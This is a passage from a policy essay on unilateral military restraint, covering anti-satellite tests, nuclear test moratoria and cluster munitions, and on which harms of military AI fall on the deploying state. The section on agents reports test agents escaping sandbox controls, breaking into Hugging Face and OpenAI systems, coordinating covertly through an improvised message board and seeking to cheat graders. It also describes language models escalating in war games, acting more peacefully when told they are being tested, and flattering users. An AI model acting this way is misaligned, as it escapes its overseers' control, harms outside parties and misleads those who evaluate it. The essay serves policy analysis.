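The drop between the first two rows could be chance, and the six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. The clear drop is between the second row and the third, where the theory predicts it. The wider the range, the less each extra €1 chip reduces the chance of disaster. With these payoffs, once the range exceeds about 15.8 chips, each player does better by leaving others to buy them. Even below that, players have to trust one another, because a single player can't prevent the disaster if nobody else buys chips.

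By contrast, Barrett (2013) found that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes no difference in theory, and an earlier experiment had the same result. For a group of states trying to stay below a limit, research that locates the limit may therefore do more good than research showing that the catastrophe would be even worse. This applies only when everyone already accepts that the loss would be very large. A state deciding alone whether to attack still needs to know how much it would suffer.

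There was no such limit for fallout. If, as Sakharov assumed, every test does some harm, governments have no safe number of tests to agree on, and each government can tell itself that one more will make little difference.

Governments differ from these students in ways that could make restraint easier or harder. The students played once and couldn't punish anyone who broke a pledge, while governments deal with one another for decades. But the students were equals, knew the exact odds, and received an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. Governments don't know the odds and may disagree about them. Some are rivals, and their officials answer to armies and voters who may not accept the sacrifice.

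Nuclear winter also differs from the game because too many warheads cause it only if there is a war, whereas players suffer the disaster whenever they fall short. If war were certain, then by the game's reasoning a range of 1,500 warheads would be narrow enough if each state considered the disaster more than 1,500 times as bad as giving up one more warhead. Any government that believed nuclear winter would cause a global famine would probably say it was that bad. But if a government puts the chance of war at 1%, the disaster has to be more than 150,000 times as bad. Many governments also believe that having fewer warheads would make an attack on them more likely, so more precise climate research would not remove their reason to keep the weapons.

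## Whether restraint lasts without verification

The unwritten pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 lasted less than three years, but France promised in 1974 to stop testing in the atmosphere and has kept that promise for more than fifty years. A government that gives up a dangerous practice without a treaty can usually resume it at will. Anti-satellite missile tests are a useful case for studying what makes such restraint last, because no treaty bans them, rivals can detect them from the ground, and the debris endangers the country that made it.

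### How debris multiplies

Objects in low orbit can collide at 10 kilometres a second or more. At that speed, a one-kilogram fragment carries about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT, enough to shatter a one-tonne satellite. The pieces can then hit other satellites. In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, predicted that collisions would eventually create fragments faster than the upper atmosphere could remove them.

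The number of collisions grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, because each object can hit any of the others. Going from 1,000 objects to 2,000 raises the number of possible pairs from about 500,000 to about 2 million. In 2009 an American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided by accident and produced more than 2,000 trackable fragments, more than Russia's 2021 missile test did.

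How long fragments stay in orbit depends mainly on their altitude, since there is less air to slow them down higher up.

| Test | Altitude of the target | Trackable fragments | Time in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | About 3,500 | Decades |
| India, March 2019 | About 280 km | About 130 | Weeks to a few years |
| Russia, November 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,500 | Mostly a few years |

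The Chinese figures come from *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) by the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that works on the safe use of space. The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) lists a total of 6,904 catalogued fragments from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests, of which 2,773 were still in orbit.

India seems to have learned from the Chinese test. Its foreign ministry said that India had chosen a low altitude for its own test to avoid leaving debris, and that any fragments would fall within weeks. Most did, but the impact threw some above the International Space Station.

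A state that carries out a test suffers only part of the harm, and its share depends on how much it has in orbit. In 2007 China had a few dozen working satellites and the United States had several hundred, so the Chinese test mostly endangered other countries' property. China now has more than a thousand satellites and a permanently crewed station. Scientists can show that a test made space more dangerous, but they can rarely trace a particular accident to it. In late 2025 debris damaged the window of a Chinese crew spacecraft, and China had to launch an empty replacement at short notice, an emergency that the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* also mentions. A fragment that cracks a window without destroying the spacecraft is too small to track, so nobody can tell whether it came from a weapons test.

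### China after 2007

China's government knew about the danger of space debris before its anti-satellite test. The Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China’s ASAT Test* notes that China belonged to an international committee on space debris and had published a plan meant partly to protect its own astronauts. But it may not have expected so many fragments. One early estimate was 800 pieces at least four inches wide, less than a quarter of the eventual count. A commentary in SpaceNews suggests that Beijing may instead have foreseen the debris and the condemnation, and accepted both because visibly destroying a satellite would prove that the weapon worked.

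A month after its 2007 anti-satellite test, China said that it planned no more like it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Anti-Satellite Test* (2007). China has kept to that, but it didn't give up the weapon. The Secure World Foundation counts more than a dozen Chinese tests since 2005, and only the 2007 test left long-lived debris. In January 2010 China fired what was probably the same interceptor at a ballistic missile. The United States accused it of another anti-satellite test in July 2014, a non-destructive one that China described as missile defence. By 2021 American intelligence had concluded that China had fielded missiles for destroying satellites in low orbit.

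A ballistic missile is a good substitute for a satellite as a test target because it passes through space but falls back to Earth, as do the pieces if an interceptor hits it. Samson (2026), in *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet*, stresses how much the technologies for hitting missiles and satellites overlap. China's engineers could therefore learn much of what they needed without making lasting debris. Once they could do so, destroying another satellite offered little extra benefit, and even a small harm to China would have outweighed it.

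Danger to China's own satellites is unlikely to have been the main reason for the change, because China had few satellites to lose when it stopped. Foreign anger is a more plausible reason. An article in The Space Review argues that American data on the fragments did much to mobilise international criticism, and that this criticism, together with the American destruction of a satellite in 2008, "arguably" changed Chinese behaviour. The American satellite was in a very low orbit, so its fragments soon fell. If the article is right, evidence of the harm mattered because it embarrassed the Chinese government, much as fallout measurements had embarrassed the French government.

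But China made its promise just after its first success. A government that has shown that its weapon works has less to gain from repeating the test, so Beijing might have stopped even if nobody had complained. Without access to Chinese records, we can't tell how much each reason mattered.

Russia also had a substitute for destructive tests and didn't stick to it. It tested its Nudol missile several times against empty points in space before hitting the satellite Cosmos 1408 in 2021, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. By then it had 14 years of evidence from the Chinese test, and two cosmonauts were in a nearby orbit. Russia may have wanted to show other countries what it could do, and shooting at an empty point would have been a less effective demonstration.

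### The American pledge

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the ground straight to their target. Canada followed in May, and France became the ninth country to join (Breaking Defense, *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote*, 2022). In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the pledge by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. By October 2023, 37 states had joined the pledge (Sooi, *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, 2023).

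Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with such missiles, so 36 of the 37 states promised not to do something they had never done. The United States also gave up little. The pledge covers tests, not weapons, and although the country has no acknowledged anti-satellite missile programme, it has missile defence interceptors in service (Secure World Foundation, 2025). The navy used a modified interceptor to destroy the satellite in 2008. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests bring a country little benefit. This evidence fits the sceptical view that states give up only what they can spare.

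Sooi interviewed diplomats and experts from both sides of the vote. Opponents said that the resolution was too narrow and that states should negotiate a binding treaty first. Several interviewees thought the issue had become extremely politicised. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill, Tong Zhao suggests that Moscow and Beijing now resist a sensible proposal more strongly if it comes from Washington, and that countries in the Global South should lead instead. Some developing countries did not make the pledge because they lacked the expertise to judge what it would commit them to.

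Other countries can check whether a state keeps a pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests. The US military publishes a catalogue of objects in orbit, and a shattered satellite can add hundreds of entries. It is much harder to see whether a state is building the missiles, but the pledge allows states to build them.

As of the end of February 2026, no destructive missile test had been publicly recorded since Russia's. Samson and Brett (2026) report in *The Counterspace Surge* that countries at war were attacking satellites only by non-destructive means, such as jamming and hacking. Hackers on both sides of the war in Ukraine carried out 161 operations against the space sector between February 2022 and March 2025. The Center for Global Security Research (2025), part of the Livermore weapons laboratory, sees China turning towards such methods because they threaten American satellites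 with less risk of escalation. States that can blind or jam a satellite have less need to destroy it, so we can't assume that concern about debris is holding them back.

The restraint could still break down. There are reports of a new Chinese interceptor, and The Washington Times (2026) quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as seeking "total orbital supremacy". The United States has awarded at least one contract for prototype space-based interceptors. Its pledge would not stop it from testing these on a satellite, because they would attack from orbit rather than from the ground.

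### Unexploded American bomblets

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing but can still go off when disturbed, so they can kill soldiers of the army that fired them if it advances over the same ground. In the Gulf War, seven American army engineers died on 26 February 1991 while clearing unexploded American bomblets from an Iraqi airfield, and other duds killed and injured more American soldiers.

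The evidence of self-inflicted harm was exceptionally clear, because the cause was certain, the victims were the US Army's own soldiers, and the army kept the records. Its leaders responded by looking for more reliable bomblets. One of the army's rocket launchers could fire 12 rockets with 644 bomblets each. The Pentagon told Congress in 2000 that about 16% of the bomblets failed to explode, which would leave more than 1,200 duds from a single salvo. A 1% failure rate would leave about 77.

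In 2001 the Pentagon decided that future cluster munitions should leave no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates extended the limit to existing stocks, so that after 2018 the United States would not use any that exceeded it. The deaths in 1991 were one reason for his policy. Another was that a few weeks earlier more than 100 countries had agreed the text of a treaty banning most cluster munitions, which the United States refused to join. Gates's policy gave American diplomats an answer to their critics and let the army keep its old munitions for another ten years.

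In November 2017 the Pentagon dropped the 2018 deadline. It kept a reliability standard for new purchases but let commanders approve the use of old munitions until enough replacements were available. The Pentagon didn't have enough reliable replacements, and war with North Korea seemed more likely than in 2008, though nobody had found that the old bomblets were any safer. The old munitions would be very useful against a large attacking army, and American troops might not have to advance over the duds.

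In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells with a failure rate that the Pentagon put at up to 2.35%. Ukraine wanted them even though the duds would lie on its own land, because it was running short of ordinary shells. The treaty banning cluster munitions has also lost a member, Lithuania, which left in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

### The Soviet testing moratorium

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped its underground nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Bidgood and Revill quote Gorbachev as saying he wanted to bring arms control "out of the dead end". He was not responding to new evidence of harm, and underground tests released little fallout. The case still shows what can happen to a limit that a rival doesn't match.

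Gorbachev renewed the moratorium several times and kept it for 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that period, and the Soviet Union resumed its own after an American test in February 1987.

President Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests, so a mutual halt would leave the United States unable to catch up. The United States was developing many new nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Some American officials also thought Moscow had run an unusual number of tests just before it stopped. Others suspected Gorbachev wanted to hold back Reagan's planned missile defences, and a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 summit suggests that this was part of the reason. Officials also remembered that Khrushchev had abruptly ended an earlier pause in 1961.

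The moratorium did have some effect later. Reagan responded to it by inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. In 1988 the two governments ran a joint experiment in measuring tests, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions.

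When Gorbachev announced another one-year moratorium on nuclear testing in October 1991, members of Congress introduced a bill to halt American tests. President George H. W. Bush signed a halt into law a year later, and Bidgood and Revill report that the United States has kept to it since. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered new tests, but his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

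The American halt has lasted more than 30 years, even though the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force. Seismometers can detect even fairly small underground explosions, so a secret test would be risky. American laboratories can also maintain their warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. India and Pakistan have each kept a moratorium since 1998, through repeated crises and without a legally binding agreement.

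### The pledges of 1991

Bush had more success with short-range nuclear weapons, which both superpowers began to withdraw in 1991. On 27 September he announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched weapons and remove those on its ships, whatever Moscow did. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, added further cuts in January 1992.

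Bush acted mainly because he feared for the security of Soviet warheads after the failed coup in Moscow that August. The warheads also endangered the Soviet Union itself, but Bidgood and Revill say it is unclear whether this worried its leaders. Some Soviet officials doubted that Bush was sincere and had to be persuaded. The expected savings may have helped, since one official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Gorbachev's advisers also considered scrapping all the Soviet Union's nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

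The American cuts fell largely on weapons that the armed forces could spare. The navy was already interested in getting rid of the nuclear cruise missiles on its surface ships, and precise conventional weapons had just proved very effective in the Gulf War. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, privately called one of the missiles that Bush cancelled "a terrible program".

The Soviet Union and then Russia adopted only some of Bush's proposals, and American officials later accused Russia of keeping ground-launched weapons it had promised to eliminate. The pledges provided for no inspections, so the accusation is hard to settle. No treaty limits these weapons today. In 2023 Russia said it was moving some to Belarus, and the US Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, the kind of weapon Bush had removed. Even so, both countries have far fewer short-range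 weapons than in 1991.

A more recent Russian pledge was less successful. In 2019, as the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles was collapsing, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO governments took little notice because they believed Russia had already deployed a missile of this kind. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, another contributor to the annex, thinks it slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, but he acknowledges the objection that Russia may have been unable to build many missiles.

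### When a rival does the same

Bidgood and Revill draw practical advice from these cases and from the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. They say a state that wants its rival to reciprocate should act when the two are at similar stages of modernising their forces. It should choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and build on recent agreements. It should also tell the rival privately before the public, to rebuild trust.

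The point about modernisation fits the history of nuclear weapons. In 1985 the United States had new weapons to test and refused to stop testing, but by 1991 both sides had largely finished building. This also supports the sceptics, since a country that has finished building loses less by agreeing to a limit. But modernisation doesn't explain why neither Russia nor China matched the American pledge in space, since by 2022 all three countries had shown that they could destroy satellites.

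The United States gave up little by making that pledge, and a president could withdraw it overnight, which may be one reason Russia and China were unimpressed. Dismantled warheads, by contrast, take years to replace. But even a larger sacrifice doesn't guarantee that other states will reciprocate. The United States destroyed its biological weapons after 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly built more.

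The evidence for private notice is the weakest. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before he announced his moratorium, and the short notice helped convince American officials that it was propaganda. Yet Bush gave even less notice in 1991, when an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the same day as the television address. Bush also telephoned Gorbachev to discuss the plan, and by then the two men knew each other well. Bidgood and Revill accept that they can't separate the effect of the call from the effects of the relationship and the cuts. They also warn against generalising from three American and Soviet cases.

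### Substitutes and monitoring

| What the state gave up | Harm to the state itself | Could rivals detect a breach? | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris-making tests (China, 2007) | Small at first, now larger | Yes | Tests against ballistic missiles | Has lasted |
| Unreliable bomblets (US, 2008) | Clear and well recorded | Only after use | Too few reliable munitions | Deadline dropped in 2017 |
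| Underground nuclear tests (USSR, 1985) | Small | Yes, except perhaps very small tests | Little | Ended after 19 months |
| Underground nuclear tests (US, 1992) | Small | Yes, except perhaps very small tests | Simulations and other experiments | Has lasted |
| Short-range nuclear weapons (US and USSR, 1991) | Risk of losing control of Soviet warheads | Hardly | Precise conventional weapons, mainly American | Has partly lasted |

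Whether a state had a substitute best matches whether its restraint lasted. Clear harm to the state itself is a weaker match. The Pentagon kept the bomblets even though they had killed American soldiers, and the American halt to underground tests has lasted even though those tests did little harm at home. Five cases can't prove much, and it is easier to recognise a good substitute once a state has settled for it. Russia's 2021 test also suggests that a substitute for one purpose, such as checking that a missile works, may not serve another, such as impressing an enemy.

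Monitoring alone did not sustain the Soviet moratorium, because Moscow could see that the United States was still testing. Both sides also made large cuts, without monitoring, to short-range weapons that neither much wanted. Monitoring matters more when a state would hold back only if it could be sure that its rival was doing the same. Radar and seismometers can provide that assurance for satellite and nuclear tests, but nothing comparable can count warheads in a bunker, which is why the dispute over Russia's short-range weapons has lasted so long.

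Evidence of harm seems to have most influenced which substitute a government chose. India aimed at a low satellite, and the Pentagon tried to make bomblets that left fewer duds. Officials in both cases wanted to reduce the damage while keeping the military benefit. When the Pentagon could not get enough reliable bomblets in time, it kept the old ones.

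## Which harms of military AI fall on the state that deploys it

The US Army kept bomblets that had killed its own engineers because it had too few reliable ones to replace them. Governments may make the same choice about military AI, meaning AI used in weapons, targeting, intelligence, cyber operations, or command and control. As in the worked example, evidence of harm will lead a state to stop using a technology unilaterally only if the state loses more than it gains from using it, whatever its rival does.

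Researchers have suggested several ways in which military AI could harm its user.

| Possible harm | Who suffers | Evidence | Could it make use a loss whatever the rival does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that hit their own side or fail in new conditions | The user's forces and nearby civilians | A well-known weakness of AI, but few public cases | Yes, for a particular weapon |
| Faster escalation | Both sides and other countries | Experiments with language models | Possibly, but a joint loss is more likely |
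| Agents that exceed their orders | The owner and outsiders | Well-documented incidents at companies | Yes, if the owner can't contain them |
| Intelligence that flatters the ruler | The user and any country it misjudges | Mostly argument | Yes, but the ruler may not notice |
| Restrictions on AI research | Researchers and companies at home and abroad | Predictions and a few examples | Unlikely |
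| A race to superintelligence | Everyone | Theory | Only if the state doubts it can control the result |

### Weapons that fail in unfamiliar conditions

A machine-learning system relies on patterns in its training examples and can fail when conditions differ from them, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. Engineers call this brittleness. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting system trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that engineers who repeatedly adjust a weapon to do well in European tests may make it worse in the tropics, even if its original training covered both. Since nobody can fully inspect how such a system reaches its decisions, an army may discover the fault only in battle.

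Suppose a drone attacks 90% of the enemy vehicles it sees and mistakes 2% of friendly vehicles for enemies. Among 50 enemy and 50 friendly vehicles, it would attack 45 enemy vehicles and 1 friendly one. In unfamiliar terrain, it might attack only 60% of enemy vehicles and mistake 20% of friendly ones, so it would attack 30 enemy vehicles and 10 friendly ones. Few armies would accept that, whatever their rivals did. But in an area with 98 enemy vehicles and 2 friendly ones, the same faulty drone would attack about 59 enemy vehicles and, on average, fewer than one friendly vehicle. The army could therefore keep the drone and use it away from its own troops, which would not protect civilians whose cars the drone mistakes for enemy vehicles.

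The best-known deaths of this kind came before modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which could identify and engage targets almost automatically, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The cause was clear. The US Army changed how crews operated the Patriot but kept it in service.

Armies rarely publish the failure rates of newer weapons, so outsiders can't tell how often AI makes such mistakes. States have deployed AI weapons without waiting for this evidence. In Ukraine, for example, Russia has widely used the Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The Lancet reportedly uses AI targeting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think uncertainty can encourage spending, because officials who don't know how well AI weapons work may overestimate them for fear of falling behind. Some officials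 may also look for a conflict in which to test them.

Autonomous weapons also spare the user's own soldiers, and a government has to weigh that benefit against any deaths from friendly fire. An earlier paper, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), argues that this benefit will make wars more frequent, since starting them will do leaders less political damage at home. It also expects that some enemies who can no longer kill the attacker's soldiers will turn to terrorism against its civilians. Such attacks would be self-inflicted harm of the same kind as the saw-edged bayonet brought on German troops, because they depend on how the enemy reacts. The prediction is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

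### Escalation at machine speed

If two rival states let machines choose some of their military responses, the machines could react to each other before any officer understood what was happening. For example, an armed system patrolling a border might misclassify warning shots as an attack and return fire, and a similar system on the other side might fire back.

The brief crash in American share prices on 6 May 2010 is a rough precedent. Automated trading helped drive prices down by about 9% and most of the way back up in little more than half an hour. A five-second halt on a futures exchange helped stop the fall, but two armies in a crisis have no authority above them that can order a pause.

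Speed is also why states automate. Suppose a state that automates alone gains 15 from reacting faster, and its slower rival loses 15. Each side that automates adds one percentage point to the chance of an accidental war, in which each country would lose 1,000. The table gives the first state's payoff.

| | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps humans in charge | 0 | −25 |
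| State automates | +5 | −20 |

Automating leaves a state better off by 5 in both columns, so both states automate and each loses 20. A state would stop alone only if its own automation raised the chance of war by more than 1.5 percentage points. Governments already expect a war between nuclear powers to be ruinous, so more evidence of that may change little. They know much less about how far automation raises the risk of war.

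Most of the available experiments address a related question, how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when asked to act as national leaders or advisers. An influential 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play eight countries over 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partially repeats that study, Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

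In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games against each other. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both players announced an intention, then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

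The 95% in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures, not the share in which they used nuclear weapons. At least one side made such threats or gestures in every game. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. These figures may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of tactical weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

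GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. However, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't completely separate their effect from that of the story. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, which is different from having only seconds to decide.

The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated the extreme but lesser step it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. A real machine error would create the same problem, because a rival would see the attack but not the fault that caused it.

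Payne's results suggest that a state which holds back alone may suffer for it. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in the open-ended games and lost all four of its games against the other two models. But every simulated game had a winner, even when it ended in nuclear strikes. In reality, retaliation or famine could make such a victory catastrophic for the attacker.

Language models look less warlike when they give a single piece of advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 escalation scenarios, varying the wording and the country they advised. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran the project jointly with Scale AI, a company that has built a model for military use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both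 Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to advise no escalation, at 58%, but also the most likely to advise nuclear use, at 1.9%.

The models' inconsistency may be a more immediate problem for the state that relies on them. The researchers asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43% of the escalation prompts. A government that consulted such a model once might mistake a chance result for considered advice. Seven of the eight models also recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the experiment can't show whether this reflects sound strategic judgement or a stereotype.

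In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. The models were tested on a game in which a nuclear-armed country competes with an unarmed one over a fictional resource. A launch wins immediately and the other country can't retaliate, so the game involves no self-inflicted harm and can't show whether danger to the user would make a model less likely to recommend a strike.

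In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war to change another government's policy. Each scenario described five features of the war as either low or high. A high chance of success raised willingness by 1.14 standard deviations, based on the spread of each model's scores. High civilian casualties lowered it by 0.81, military casualties by 0.33 and economic cost by only 0.29. A leader relying on these models might therefore hear much more about the chance of winning than about the harm the war would do. However, the experiment gave no figures for casualties or economic cost, so the answers may reflect modest losses.

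Adding a sentence saying that the models were being tested for alignment with human values cut their average willingness from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models became more peaceful. But economic cost and military casualties then had even less influence relative to the other features. A government that tested a model before adopting it might therefore see more restraint than it would get in a crisis, and learn little about how harm to its own country affects the model's decisions.

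None of these experiments measures how much military automation increases the chance of war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic danger is that models shape the reports and options that reach those humans. The experiments give a state good reason to distrust a model's advice in a crisis, but much less reason to accept being slower than its rival.

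### Agents that exceed their orders

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the internet or running code, with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nobody had told them to do any of this. The incident happened during an internal company test, not a military deployment.

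Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had improvised (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 agents joined the attack, many of them after writing in their reasoning that it was wrong or outside their task.

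The attack benefited neither the agents nor OpenAI. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to cheat. Most already had the correct answer but expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Some of the harm fell on OpenAI itself. The agents knocked out an internal server in early July and later gained administrator access to a research cluster. The company locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training. It says the agents did not affect customer data. Hugging Face separately disclosed the intrusion on its systems, but the independent investigation did not cover the damage to OpenAI's own systems, so the evidence of self-inflicted harm comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate it.

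OpenAI had warnings but did not stop in time. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and some message-board activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders who responded to the server failure in July did not know how significant the message board was. Someone had measured the problem, which is one of the six links from evidence to policy, but the finding did not reach the people who could have acted on it. A military organisation that divides secret work among separate teams could easily fail in the same way.

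The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The problem is therefore not confined to one test, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many times agents ran without trouble.

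An army that used agents for cyberattacks would recreate some of the conditions behind the OpenAI incident. It would want agents that don't refuse to break into computers and that keep trying when a target is difficult. It could isolate them more strictly during training, but an agent has to reach outside networks to attack an enemy. If an agent went beyond its orders, it might damage the army's own systems or an ally's, or attack a country the army didn't want to fight.

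Russia has already damaged one of its own companies with a less sophisticated cyberweapon. In June 2017, according to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine. The program contained no AI but spread by itself across the world, hitting companies including Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. Moscow denied responsibility. Western governments have since blamed Russia for other destructive attacks, including one in 2022 on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used, so the damage at home doesn't seem to have deterred it.

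An AI agent that attacks its owner's systems harms the owner whether or not a rival also uses agents. But the harm would have to be very large to outweigh the value of a successful cyberweapon. A government that expects better containment to prevent most of the harm will probably try containment first, as OpenAI has done.

### Intelligence that flatters the ruler

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could mislead autocrats who use it to learn what people think. A system that reads millions of messages may appeal to them because they already struggle to get honest reports from their officials, and it could gauge opinion without an election or an open debate. MediaPost's *The decline of western civilization optimized* quotes Farrell, Newman and Wallace's warning that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

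Censorship could mislead an AI system that estimates a government's support from online posts. Suppose 60 people in every 100 support the government and say so online, but only one in ten of the other 40 dares to object. The system would find 60 favourable posts and 4 critical ones, and estimate support at 94%. If support then fell to 40 people, it would find 40 favourable posts and 6 critical ones, and estimate 87%. The ruler would have lost his majority, but the estimate would have fallen by only seven points. Collecting more posts would not correct the error, because most opponents would still be afraid to post.

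If the ruler then bases policy on the estimate, there may be nobody to correct him. Farrell and colleagues contrast this with democracies, where people who suffer from a biased system can protest and have some chance of redress. An autocracy may have at least as much bias, but its leaders are less likely to see it.

The harm from an unreliable military AI system falls first on the state that uses it, whatever its rivals do. In military intelligence, the harm could also spread to other states. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its leaders reportedly received overconfident assessments that their forces would meet little resistance. People supplied those assessments, but a model trained on years of similar reports could repeat the mistake while appearing objective.

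Farrell and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT's public release, and they reason about how censored information affects a system rather than documenting a measured failure of an autocrat's AI. A careful ruler could limit the problem by giving his analysts uncensored foreign data or by checking the system against confidential surveys. AI can flatter users in democracies too, since Chupilkin cites research in which language models adjusted their answers to suit a user's beliefs.

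This kind of harm is especially unlikely to restrain the government that suffers it. A dead soldier or a disabled server is easy to notice, but a ruler who receives flattering intelligence may think the system is working well. Warnings from abroad are also easy to dismiss. A Taiwanese defence ministry journal published a Chinese translation of Farrell and colleagues' work in June 2023, but Beijing has good reason to distrust that source.

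### Damage to AI research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue in both papers that AI weapons will damage the research they depend on. Civilian and military AI use many of the same methods, so a government that regards AI as vital to its defence may restrict publications, foreign students and international collaboration. Universities may also move towards military work because that is where the funding is.

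The 2024 paper cites existing restrictions, including American visa bans on some Chinese researchers and limits on exports of advanced chips. It also cites the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War. He later led the development of China's rocket programme, so the expulsion gave a rival the expertise that the United States lost.

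Simmons-Edler and colleagues also argue that many of these restrictions won't keep AI weapons from spreading. The V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in a coordinated swarm, needs a computer capable of about 100 trillion operations a second. The American export limit they cite was 4,800 trillion, or 48 times as much. A chip too weak to fall under the controls could therefore be more than powerful enough for a weapon. In that case a state would harm itself by disrupting research, without achieving its stated purpose.

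But the damage comes from how governments respond to the weapons, not from using them. A state could deploy armed drones without restricting its universities. The existing controls also have other purposes, such as slowing a rival's economy, so we can't attribute all the damage they do to AI weapons. Much of the argument is a forecast by AI researchers about their own field. They have useful knowledge of it but also an interest in avoiding regulation.

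A government might accept the forecast and carry on, as China's leaders did with their internet controls. Scientists who lose foreign colleagues or the chance to publish probably have little influence over a defence ministry.

### The race to superintelligence

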